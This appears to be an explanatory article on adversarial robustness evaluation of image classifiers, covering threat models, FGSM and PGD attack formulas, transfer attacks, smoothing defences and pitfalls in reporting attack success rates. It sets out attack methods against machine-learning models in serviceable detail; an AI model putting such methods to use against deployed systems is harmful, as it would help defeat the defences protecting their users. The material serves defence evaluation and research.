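# Defence strength and attack success in adversarial robustness evaluation

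## What a robustness evaluation measures

An adversarial robustness evaluation tests how a machine-learning model behaves when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. The evaluator runs an attack, a procedure that searches for harmful alterations, and reports how often it succeeds. Developers use these tests to judge defences, which are changes to a model, its training or its inputs that are meant to make attacks harder. Most of the methods come from work on image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, trace the subject back further, to 2004, when researchers fooled spam filters by changing the e-mails.

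An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within stated limits, to make a model get it wrong. In a well-known case from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixel values of a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet recognised. The shift was 0.007 on the model's internal scale, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. A person cannot see the change, but GoogLeNet assigned the altered photograph to a different class.

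Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such a small change is enough by starting with a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose there are *n* input numbers, the weights have average size *m*, and the attacker moves every number by ε in whichever direction raises the total. The total then grows by ε × *m* × *n*. With 150,000 input numbers, a hypothetical average weight of 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the total grows by 10.5, although no single number has changed visibly. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen to them.

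### The threat model

An attack success rate means little unless the evaluator states what the attacker was trying to do and what the attacker had to work with. These assumptions form the threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The paper also points out that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially false. For example, an attacker who may replace the whole image will always succeed.

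An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). Sometimes only one kind of error matters. The maker of a malware detector, for example, cares about malicious programs that pass as harmless and may care very little about the reverse.

For images, the attacker's capability is usually defined by a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to an input under a stated measure of distance. Three common measures are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, the ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean distance between the two images, and the ℓ0 norm, which is the number of altered pixels. A budget of 8/255 under ℓ∞ lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The same number under ℓ2 would set a very different limit. Real attackers need not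 respect any such limit, and Carlini and colleagues concede that this threat model is highly limited. They defend it because it is precise and because a classifier that fails under these small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

Robustness research follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that assumes the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, but Carlini and colleagues require that it be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for every input can meet that standard, but a fixed random vector added to every output cannot, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. The American standards institute NIST (2025) accepts that full knowledge is a very strong assumption, and justifies it as a test against worst-case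 adversaries.

### Accuracy and attack success

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, but what counts as an attempt varies between studies.

A hypothetical evaluation uses ten images and a defence with a weak and a strong setting. At the weak setting, the model classifies eight images correctly before an untargeted attack, which then causes it to misclassify four of those eight. At the strong setting, the model classifies only six correctly before the attack, which then causes it to misclassify two of those six.

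| | Weak setting | Strong setting |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 8 of 10 (80%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Robust accuracy | 4 of 10 (40%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Success rate among images first classified correctly | 4 of 8 (50%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Success rate with earlier errors counted as successes | 6 of 10 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

One success rate shows a large improvement at the stronger setting, and the other shows none. The model gives four right answers under attack at both settings, and the apparent gain comes entirely from two images that it gets wrong at the stronger setting even without an attack.

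Published attack success rates use one of two denominators, the correctly classified images or all the test images. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) uses the correctly classified images for untargeted attacks and all the images for targeted ones. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) uses all the test images and treats the result as robust accuracy from the attacker's perspective. The success rate equals one minus robust accuracy under both conventions only if the model makes no errors on clean inputs. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of black-box attacks on strong defences, states this condition. An evaluator should therefore publish the denominator and the clean accuracy with any success rate.

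The problem is wider for systems that generate text, where no correct label exists and a judge must decide whether an answer is harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. The threat model defines that probability by specifying what counts as success, which requests the attacker might make and the conditions of the attack. Expressing two rates as percentages does not make them comparable if they estimate different probabilities.

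### Why attacks stand in for the worst case

The quantity that a defender would like to know is how badly the model does when the attacker makes the best possible choice for every input. In symbols, this worst-case loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\le \varepsilon} L(f(x'),y)\right]$$

Here *x* is an input, *y* is its correct label, *f* is the model, *D* measures distance, and the loss *L* grows as the model's answer gets worse. The maximum runs over every altered input *x′* within the budget, and 𝔼 denotes the average over inputs.

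The average is easy to estimate from a few hundred or thousand examples, but the maximum is hard to compute. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers, and a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 values for each, which makes roughly 10^3780 candidate images, too many to try. *RobustBlack* notes that, for the usual distance measures, computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so no efficient general method is known. Random testing can also miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, which a million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing.

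So evaluators search with attacks, and the results of a search are lopsided. If an attack finds an image within the budget that the model misclassifies, it has proved a failure, and anyone can check it by running the model on that image. If the attack finds nothing, there may be nothing to find, or the search may have been poor. Measured robust accuracy can only equal or exceed the true value, and the measured success rate can only equal or fall short of the true one. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, make the same point about distances. The smallest harmful change that an attack has found is an upper bound on the smallest that exists, and a high robust accuracy may reflect a strong defence or simply a weak attack. Safety is a claim that *no* attack works, and running attacks cannot establish it. (Mathematical proofs can do so for some models and inputs, and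 the resulting figure is called certified accuracy.)

### Searching with gradients: FGSM and PGD

How good the search is depends on the algorithm. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, makes one move:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters. The gradient ∇ₓL lists, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose slightly. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss. For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, this is the most damaging change that an ℓ∞ budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM with ε = 0.25, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

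In a deep network the loss surface curves, and the best direction at the original image may be a bad one a little further on. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the central tool of both their attacks and their training. With the gradient taken at the current image, its update rule is

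$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size α sets how far each pixel value moves at each step. *S* is the set of permitted changes, and the projection Π replaces any image outside the budget with the nearest permitted one. Under ℓ∞, this means clipping each pixel value to its permitted range. Suppose a pixel value is 100 in the original image, with ε = 8 and α = 2, so it must stay between 92 and 108. The attack first picks a random starting value within the budget, say 103. If the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection clips to 108. If the gradient later changes sign, the value can come down again, whereas FGSM can't make this correction because it takes only one step.

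PGD's random start lets an evaluator run the attack several times from different points and keep any success. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This inference is reasonable for the networks they studied, though they admit that isolated points with much higher loss could exist. It cannot be relied on under gradient masking, where a model's gradients do not lead to adversarial examples that nevertheless exist.

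The measured robustness of a network depends on the attack algorithm. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, and attacked it with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. An evaluator who used only FGSM would have overestimated the network's robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

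### What the attacker knows and where the attack is computed

FGSM and PGD need the model's gradients, which not every attacker can get. The common names for attacks overlap because they describe partly what the attacker knows and partly which system the attacker uses to compute the altered inputs.

| Attack | What the attacker knows | System used to compute the attack |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model, its parameters and its defence | The defended model |
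| Black-box | At most the model's outputs | The defended model, through queries, or a substitute |
| Static | Varies, but the attacker gets no feedback from the defended model while computing the attack | Any system other than the defended model itself, followed by a replay against that model |
| Transfer | Often the training data or rough design of the target | A different model |
| Adaptive | How this particular defence works | Usually the full defence, with an attack redesigned to suit it |

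A transfer attack is a static attack that the attacker computes on a different model, which may or may not have the same defence. An attacker can also prepare a static attack on the target model with its defence switched off. For black-box attackers who can query the target, Dong and colleagues distinguish score-based attacks, where the attacker sees the probability that the model gives to each class, from decision-based attacks, where the attacker sees only the predicted class.

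Distinguishing white-box attacks from adaptive ones is useful to evaluators, although NIST includes adaptive attacks in its definition of white-box attacks. An evaluator can have every parameter of a defended model and still run an off-the-shelf attack with its default settings. Carlini and colleagues consider that insufficient because researchers tuned those defaults against earlier defences, and the attack may work badly or fail on a new one.

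The network used to compute an attack can affect measured accuracy more than the attack algorithm does. Mądry and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network against seven-step PGD computed on three different networks. Accuracy was 50.0% when they computed the attack on the target network itself, 64.2% when they transferred it from an independently trained copy, and 86.0%, barely below the accuracy on clean images, when they transferred it from a copy trained only on ordinary images. A defender who knew only the last result could easily conclude that the network was robust.

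### The settings on each side

In a robustness evaluation, both the defence and the attack have adjustable strength. Defence strength may mean the size of a filter that smooths the image, the amount of random noise added to it, the perturbation budget used in training or, for some language models, the length of reasoning before an answer. Attack strength covers the perturbation budget and the number of iterations, restarts and queries.

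A larger perturbation budget ε allows the attacker to use more images, so it can lower the defence's worst-case accuracy. More iterations or restarts don't change the worst-case accuracy, but they improve the attack's search for it. Dong and colleagues therefore plot two curves for each defence, one against the perturbation budget and one against iterations or queries. On the second curve, a defence that falls to zero accuracy after 100 iterations looks more resistant than one that falls after 10, although both have a worst-case accuracy of zero.

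When an evaluator strengthens the defence and leaves the other settings alone, the effect on attack success is hard to predict. The change may alter the model's clean accuracy, its true robustness and the attack's ability to find failures all at once, and the evaluator sees only the resulting success rate.

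## Which curves must move in one direction and which may turn

Increasing some settings in a robustness evaluation can move the result in only one direction. If the result moves the other way, something is wrong with the attack or the record-keeping. Other settings have no such guarantee, so a reversal may be a real property of the defence. The guarantees are easiest to derive for a perfect attacker, who always finds a harmful input if the budget contains one.

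### A larger perturbation budget

Every image within 4/255 of the original also lies within 8/255 of it. A perfect attacker with the larger budget can therefore repeat every success from the smaller one. Scionis and colleagues write this in terms of *d\**(*x*), the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify input *x*. It is zero if the model already gets *x* wrong. True robust accuracy over *N* inputs is then

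$$\rho^*(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[d^*(x_i)>\varepsilon\right]$$

The bracketed term equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Raising ε can turn a 1 into a 0 but never a 0 into a 1, so the curve, which starts at clean accuracy, can only fall or stay level. The same reasoning applies to targeted attacks. It also applies to both common denominators of the success rate, because ε does not affect which unaltered images the model classifies correctly.

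Robust accuracy is also limited at large budgets. Carlini and colleagues point out that an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, lets the attacker turn any image into the same solid grey. A deterministic model gives that grey image a single label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy at this budget cannot exceed 10%.

Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to check that success strictly increases with the budget, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) treats a missing increase as a warning sign. The proof shows only that success cannot fall as the budget grows. Success can stay level between two budgets if no input's smallest harmful change falls between them.

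The measured success rate of a real attack can fall as its budget ε grows. Suppose an input is a single number, and the model errs only when the attacker raises that number by between 0.3 and 0.5. A one-step attack such as FGSM moves the input by the full budget. At ε = 0.4 it raises the number by 0.4 and succeeds, but at ε = 0.6 it overshoots and fails, even though the larger budget still allows a shift of 0.4. The measured success rate falls from 100% to 0%, although the model is no safer.

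The remedy is to carry successes forward from smaller budgets to larger ones. In *When Normalization Selects the Sign*, Friedewald, Alla and colleagues (2026) did this when they attacked a small simulated quantum classifier meant to detect falsified power-grid measurements. At each budget, they kept the strongest candidate from all the smaller budgets. They also reported the separate path of each attack. An evaluator should keep these separate results because the corrected curve can't fall, even when the search is poor.

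Minimum-norm attacks also avoid the problem. They search for the smallest change to each input that causes an error, so the whole curve comes from one distance per input and cannot turn.

All of this assumes that the correct label stays the same while the attacker alters the input. The first test by Friedewald and colleagues broke this assumption. They injected false data into clean recordings but kept the label "clean", so a detector that correctly reported the injection could be marked wrong. The resulting curve can fall as the theory requires even when it counts correct detections as errors.

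Two models' curves may also cross, even though each can only fall. Scionis and colleagues re-ranked published defences at budgets other than the usual one, using AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Under the ℓ2 norm, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ranking. A strong defence setting can therefore be more robust than a weak one at one budget and less robust at another, without any error in the evaluation.

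### More attacks and more iterations

When an evaluator uses several attacks, an input should count as robust only if all of them fail on it. In symbols, measured accuracy for a set of attacks *A* is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{a\in A} c\big(a(x_i)\big)$$

where *a*(*x*) is the image that attack *a* produces and *c* is 1 if the model classifies that image correctly and 0 otherwise. Another attack gives the minimum one more value to choose from, so accuracy can fall or stay level but cannot rise. Averaging the results of separate attacks gives no such protection. If one attack leaves 40% accuracy and a feeble second one leaves 80%, the average is 60%, although the model withstands both attacks on at most 40% of the inputs.

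Replacing one attack with another can move the result either way, even if both have the same name. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, scored attack programs by how closely each matched the best results from all the attacks they tested. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. They attribute the difference to details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss function.

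Running a single attack for more iterations raises a similar question, because PGD produces a new image at every step and the evaluator has to choose which one to count. In the example with errors between 0.3 and 0.5, suppose the budget is 0.6 and the attack moves up by 0.1 at each step. The third, fourth and fifth images fool the model, but the sixth does not. An attack that returns its last image therefore succeeds if it runs for five steps and fails if it runs for six. If it returns the best image so far, it succeeds from the third step onwards, and on a deterministic model further steps cannot undo that.

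Widely used software got this wrong. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD implementations in four popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last image even when an earlier one had worked. They call the result a silent success and looked for it in earlier evaluations, using 100 samples for each:

| Defence or model | Samples with a silent success |
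|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest outputs of each layer | 23% |
| Random transformations of the input image | 33% |
| MalConv, a detector of Windows malware | 12% |

For the first two, correcting this error and other faults in the attack cut robust accuracy from 67% to 9% and from 32% to 0%. Pintor and colleagues don't separate the effect of each correction.

Keeping the best image guarantees that the curve moves in one direction only if the longer run repeats the shorter one and then continues. Many attacks break this condition because their step size depends on the number of steps. If each step is ε divided by the number of steps, a run of 20 steps visits different images from a run of 10 and may miss a failure that the shorter run found. The evaluator can restore the guarantee by pooling the successes of both runs.

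"Best" must also mean that the model misclassifies the image, because a misclassified image can have a lower loss than a correctly classified one. Suppose there are three classes. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and the others 0.30 each, it classifies the image correctly with a cross-entropy loss of 0.92. If it gives the correct class 0.45 and another class 0.55, it misclassifies the image, but the loss is only 0.80. An attack that keeps the image with the highest loss would discard the misclassified one.

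In a typical evaluation, accuracy falls as the attack takes more steps, as expected. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) proposes a randomised defence and reports its accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 79.80% after 10 PGD steps, 77.90% after 20, 76.51% after 50 and 76.10% after 100. The paper describes the steady fall as consistent with useful gradients. This is fairly weak evidence, because accuracy can hardly do anything but fall when the search keeps its successes, and because the defence's developers ran the test themselves.

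### Randomised models need fresh draws

Some defences add random noise or choose a random transformation each time they classify an image. The same altered image may then fool the model on one draw and fail on the next, so *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) argues that it no longer makes sense to speak of a fixed set of adversarial examples. If robust accuracy means the probability of a correct answer, averaged over the random draws, the rule for ε still holds, because a larger ε gives a perfect attacker at least as good a choice of images. The rule for iterations must be applied more carefully to these defences.

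Suppose a randomised model misclassifies an unaltered image on 2% of draws. An attack that tests 100 barely changed versions of that image and stops at the first error will appear to succeed about 87% of the time (1 − 0.98^100), even though its changes didn't cause the error. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) describes this problem for a classifier that may decline to answer. With enough repetitions, the classifier will probably reject even a clean image at least once. The paper avoids the problem by using a fixed set of noise vectors throughout each series of attacks, which makes the model deterministic during the test.

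The other solution is to save the attack's chosen image and classify it again with fresh draws. If the model gets it wrong on 30 of 100 new draws, the estimated success rate for that image is 30%. This rate can fall as the attack runs longer, because the attack may replace a good image with a worse one that looked better because of a lucky draw.

However, an attacker who can resubmit the same image has an advantage. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 83%. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) finds that an attacker who queries repeatedly is more likely to succeed against a randomised defence than against a deterministic version of it. The threat model should therefore state how many attempts the attacker gets.

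### Defence strength has no such rule

Strengthening a defence produces a different model. Its errors need not be a subset of the weaker version's errors, so the argument from nested sets does not apply. Robust accuracy still cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can always leave the input alone.

This limit forces some curves to turn. A smoothing filter may remove small adversarial changes at a moderate setting, but at an extreme setting it erases the picture. If the filter makes every image identical, the model gives them all the same answer and gets 10% right when there are ten equally common classes. Any higher robust accuracy at a moderate setting must therefore disappear on the way. (Adversarial training leaves the input intact, but it can collapse for reasons of its own.)

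An invented example shows how the turn happens. Robust accuracy is clean accuracy multiplied by the recovery rate, which here means the share of initially correct answers that remain correct under attack.

| Defence setting | Clean accuracy | Recovery rate | Robust accuracy | Attack success among images first classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 100% | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Low | 95% | 0.6 | 57% | 40% |
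| Medium | 85% | 0.8 | 68% | 20% |
| High | 60% | 0.9 | 54% | 10% |

From the medium to the high setting, the recovery rate improves by about 13% in relative terms while clean accuracy falls by 29%, so their product falls. It would fall even if the attacker were perfect. The last column doesn't show this fall because its success rate excludes images that the defence itself causes the model to misclassify. A developer who looked only at that column would choose the high setting and get fewer correct answers, both with and without an attack.

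If the attack is imperfect, even an apparent peak in robustness may be at the wrong setting, because the setting that looks best may be the one where the attack missed the most adversarial examples.

### Transfer attacks have no such rule either

In a transfer attack, a larger ε or more iterations helps the attacker fool the substitute model, but the same perturbations may not fool the target. Larger budgets still tend to help. *BlackboxBench* (2023) found that success rose clearly with ε for every transfer method it compared, although in other experiments success has fallen as the budget grew.

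### Two reversals in a study of 18 ImageNet models

These curves are easy to misread. One example comes from *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which compared 18 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Su, Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 test images at random and excluded those that the model under attack already misclassified.

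One experiment used FGSM to push each model towards a randomly chosen wrong class. The attack succeeded less than 3% of the time at every setting, and its success fell as ε grew. Untargeted FGSM succeeded more often with a larger ε, as expected. A perfect targeted attack would never succeed less often with a larger ε, so the decline must come from the attack. In support of this, an iterative version of FGSM achieved high targeted success on all 18 models with only ten steps. Su and colleagues also conclude that FGSM is a weak attack and that targeted attacks need iteration.

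The other experiment used the C&W attack, which searches for a small change under the ℓ2 norm and has a confidence setting, κ. The attack counts as successful only if the target class's logit, its raw score before conversion to a probability, exceeds every other logit by at least κ. At κ = 0 the attack succeeded almost every time on nearly all the models, and raising κ lowered its success. For a perfect attacker with a fixed budget, raising κ can never increase the success rate, because every image that meets the higher threshold also meets the lower one.

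This fall in success did not indicate greater robustness. At κ = 40 the attack almost never succeeded against the small network MobileNet-0.50-160, even though that network was among the most vulnerable of the 18 when measured by the size of change needed to fool it. Su and colleagues explain that different networks produce logits on different scales, so a gap of 40 is much harder to reach on some than on others. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten would leave every prediction unchanged, but a gap of 4 would become a gap of 40.

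The study also found that some settings had opposite effects on different models. Using fewer iterations of iterative FGSM usually made its images transfer better to other networks, and raising κ did the same for EAD-L1, an attack closely related to C&W. Tuning an attack to succeed on the model used to compute it can therefore make it less effective against another.

### Expected directions and what a reversal implies

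The table applies when the test inputs, their labels and the definition of success stay fixed. The model also stays fixed in every row except the last.

| Setting increased | Expected effect on attack success | Is a reversal possible? | What a reversal implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation budget, with a perfect attacker or with earlier successes carried forward | Rises or stays level | No | An error in the record-keeping |
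| Perturbation budget, with a separate search each time | Usually rises | Yes | The larger search missed failures that the smaller one found |
| Number of attacks, keeping the worst result for each input | Rises or stays level | No on a deterministic model | An error in combining the results |
| Iterations, keeping the best image from one continued run | Rises or stays level | No on a deterministic model | The longer run followed a different path, or the attack discarded a success |
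| Iterations, returning the last image | Usually rises | Yes | The attack may have found an error and moved past it |
| Iterations against a randomised model, with fresh draws for the final test | Usually rises | Yes | Chance, or a worse choice of image |
| Required confidence κ, at a fixed perturbation budget | Falls or stays level | Yes, with an imperfect search | A rise means that the search at lower confidence missed successes |
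| Perturbation budget in a transfer attack | Usually rises | Yes | Changes that suit the substitute work less well on the target |
| Iterations in a transfer attack | No fixed direction | Yes | The attack may have become too specific to the substitute |
| Defence strength | No fixed direction | Yes | A real loss of robustness or a change in how well the attack works; clean accuracy and stronger attacks help to tell which |

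## Testing a defence with attacks prepared on another model

Reusing existing adversarial examples is the way to test a defence that takes the least computation. The evaluator attacks an unprotected network once, saves the altered images and runs each version of the defended model on them. Testing a new defence setting then takes one run of the model per image, whereas a fresh 100-step PGD attack would take about 100 gradient calculations per image.

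Replaying saved attack images can prove that a defence fails, because any image within the perturbation budget that fools the defended model is a real failure, regardless of how it was found. A low success rate is much weaker evidence that the defence works. Suppose the defence adds a filter *h* that processes each image before it reaches the unprotected network *f*. The attack searched for images that raise the loss of *f*(*x′*), but the evaluator checks whether *f*(*h*(*x′*)) is correct. The filtered network behaves like a different model, so the replay has the weaknesses of a transfer attack even though both systems share every parameter.

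### Smoothing filters against stored attacks

In *An Adaptive View of Adversarial Robustness from Test-time Smoothing Defense*, Tang, Fan and Yezzi (2019) ran such a test, first strengthening the filter against a fixed attack, then lengthening the attack against fixed filters.

Tang and colleagues started with ResNet-152, a 152-layer image classifier, and kept the 39,156 ImageNet validation images that it classified correctly, so its accuracy on them was 100% before any attack or filtering. They attacked the unprotected network with untargeted PGD, using 20 iterations and two budgets, ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.05. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these budgets allow changes of roughly 2.5 and 13 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. They call the attacks white-box, which is true for ResNet-152 alone, but the attacks are static against the filtered system because PGD never used the filter.

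The defence smooths each image before classification, on the assumption that adversarial images are noisier than ordinary ones. Tang and colleagues tried seven filters and focused on four, because the other three gave accuracies 20–30% lower.

| Filter | How it smooths | Setting that measures its strength |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbourhood | Size of the neighbourhood |
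| Bilateral | Averages too, but gives less weight to neighbours of very different brightness | Diameter of the neighbourhood |
| Anisotropic diffusion | Blends neighbouring pixels repeatedly, but less across edges | Number of repetitions |
| Modified curvature motion | Treats the colour image as a surface and repeatedly flattens its bumps | Number of repetitions |

Anisotropic diffusion changes the image *I* at a rate of div(*c*∇*I*). One choice of *c* is exp(−(‖∇*I*‖/*K*)²), where ‖∇*I*‖ measures how sharply brightness changes at a pixel and *K* is a constant. In flat areas, *c* is close to 1 and pixels blend freely. At an edge where ‖∇*I*‖ is twice *K*, *c* is only about 0.02, so the edge stays fairly sharp.

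For all four filters, accuracy on the attacked images first rose and then fell as smoothing increased. With the same number of diffusion steps for every image, anisotropic diffusion gave 72.2% accuracy at ε = 0.01 and 55.5% at ε = 0.05.

Tang and colleagues then fixed each filter at its best setting and varied the length of the PGD attack from 1 to 100 iterations. The filtered network's accuracy first fell, as expected, but then rebounded. Without a filter, accuracy kept falling and settled at a low level, so the longer attacks still worked on the network PGD had computed them for. The filter settings don't obviously explain the rebound either, because Tang and colleagues had tuned them against 20-step attacks, which gives no reason to expect better results against longer ones.

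### Testing the "detour" explanation

Tang and colleagues explain both reversals with a geometric picture they call a "detour". An attack moves an image away from its original position in the space of all possible images. Smoothing then moves the image back along a different route from the attack's, which may enter a region that the network classifies correctly and then leave it again. With too little smoothing, the image stops short of that region, and with too much, it goes past. A longer attack changes where the return route begins, so the same amount of smoothing could leave the image in a better place.

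This explanation fits the curves, but simpler ones do too. A strong filter removes detail that the network needs, which lowers clean accuracy and so limits robust accuracy. To check whether this is enough to explain the fall in robust accuracy, an evaluator can apply the same filter settings to unaltered images. If accuracy on those images drops at the same settings as accuracy under attack, the more complicated explanation adds little.

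The rebound happened because the replayed images became less effective against the filter. The filtered network did not become more robust, since extra PGD steps don't change its worst-case accuracy.

An invented example shows one way this could happen. Suppose a smoothing filter removes the fine part of each adversarial change but leaves the coarse part, and the filtered network misclassifies an image when the coarse part reaches 4 units. After 20 attack steps, the coarse part is 5 units and the fine part is 3. The next 80 steps raise the unprotected network's loss by increasing the fine part to 9, but the coarse part shrinks to 3. The unprotected network misclassifies the images from both step 20 and step 100, while the filtered network misclassifies only the image from step 20.

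Tang and colleagues stored the PGD images as JPEG files, which makes the curves harder to interpret. They reasoned that strong attacks survive the rounding of pixel values, but JPEG also discards fine detail, so it acts as a mild filter. Its errors can be as large as the smaller budget, and it may push some pixels slightly beyond ε. If the unfiltered accuracies come from the same files, JPEG did not undo the long attacks by itself, but it could have removed part of the perturbation and left less for the smoothing filter to remove.

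The other problem is that Tang and colleagues switched from the full set to a subset of 5,000 images at iteration 50 to save computing time. They attribute a bump in the curves to this switch. If they drew the subset at random, sampling error would be only about 1.3 percentage points either way at an accuracy near 70%. If they took whole classes, the error could be far larger, because accuracy with anisotropic diffusion ranged from below 20% in the worst class to almost 100% in the best. Comparisons between results from before and after the switch are therefore unreliable, but the switch does not affect a rise that occurs entirely before or entirely after it.

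The study shows that moderate smoothing recovered many images from this attack, and that very strong smoothing recovered fewer. A peak in the middle is likely for other attacks too, since extreme smoothing destroys the picture. Its position is much less certain, because Tang and colleagues tuned the filters on the same attacked images they used to score them. The rebound is reasonable evidence that a longer static attack can be a worse test of a filter. But the 72.2% and 55.5% are not estimates of accuracy against an attacker who knows about the smoothing. Such an attacker could do much more damage.

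The rebound also means that an evaluator should count an image as a failure if any run fools the network on it. Suppose a 20-step attack fools the filtered network on images 1 to 4 out of ten, and a 100-step attack fools it on images 3 to 5. Accuracy is 60% under the first attack and 70% under the second. Together the attacks fool the network on five images, so its robust accuracy is at most 50%. Reporting only the 100-step run would overstate it by at least 20 percentage points.

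### Choosing the smoothing or the images after seeing the answers

Tang and colleagues found that some images needed more smoothing than others. They applied anisotropic diffusion to each attacked image for up to 30 steps and recorded the smallest number of steps that restored the correct class. When they counted an image as correct if any number of steps up to 30 restored its class, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 83.6% at ε = 0.01 and from 55.5% to 70.1% at ε = 0.05.

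A deployed system could not achieve these gains in the same way, because it would not have the correct label. It would produce a series of predictions, perhaps "cat" after four steps and "dog" after nine, with no rule for when to stop. The scoring rule is also generous, since a program that output all 1,000 ImageNet labels in turn would score 100%. Tang and colleagues therefore describe the higher figures as an upper bound and leave the design of a stopping rule to future work. The experiment does show that using one fixed number of steps for every image is a compromise. At the smaller budget, about 4,500 images that were misclassified with the fixed number were classified correctly with a different number.

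They also showed that the choice of test images can easily decide a comparison. For each filter, they took the attacked images that the network classified correctly after smoothing and kept a subset of more than 20,000 that it classified with high confidence. They then ran the other filters on that subset. The table gives accuracy at ε = 0.01.

| Filter used to select the subset | Anisotropic diffusion | Bilateral | Mean |
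|---|---|---|---|
| Anisotropic diffusion | 100% | 88.5% | 93.8% |
| Bilateral | 92.8% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Mean | 93.6% | 89.3% | 100% |

Each filter beats its nearest rival by more than six percentage points on its own subset. The 100% figures were guaranteed because the selection had removed every failure. A subset of 20,000 images would normally make sampling error tiny, but its size does not correct a biased selection. An evaluator should therefore choose the images before looking at any of the defence's results.

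### How a long attack overfits its source

Researchers say a transfer attack overfits when it improves against its source model but gets worse against others. The term comes from training, where a model learns peculiarities of its training data that don't help it with new data. Similarly, the attack exploits peculiarities of its source model that other models don't share.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, tested this on seven ImageNet classifiers. They used 1,000 images that all seven classified correctly, an ℓ∞ budget of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, and three untargeted attacks. The first two were FGSM and a ten-step version of it. The third added momentum, which carries part of each earlier gradient forward into the next step:

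$$g^{t+1}=\mu g^t+\frac{\nabla_x L(x^t,y)}{\lVert\nabla_x L(x^t,y)\rVert_1},\qquad x^{t+1}=x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g^{t+1})$$

The factor μ sets how much weight the attack gives to earlier gradients. At μ = 0 this is the ordinary iterative attack, and at μ = 1, the study's usual setting, it adds up all the gradients so far after scaling each to the same size. If the gradient for one pixel value is positive for several steps and then briefly negative, the sum may stay positive, in which case the attack keeps increasing that value.

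The table gives success rates for images computed on the classifier Inception v3.

| Target model | FGSM | Ten steps, no momentum | Ten steps with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 itself | 72.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet v2-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
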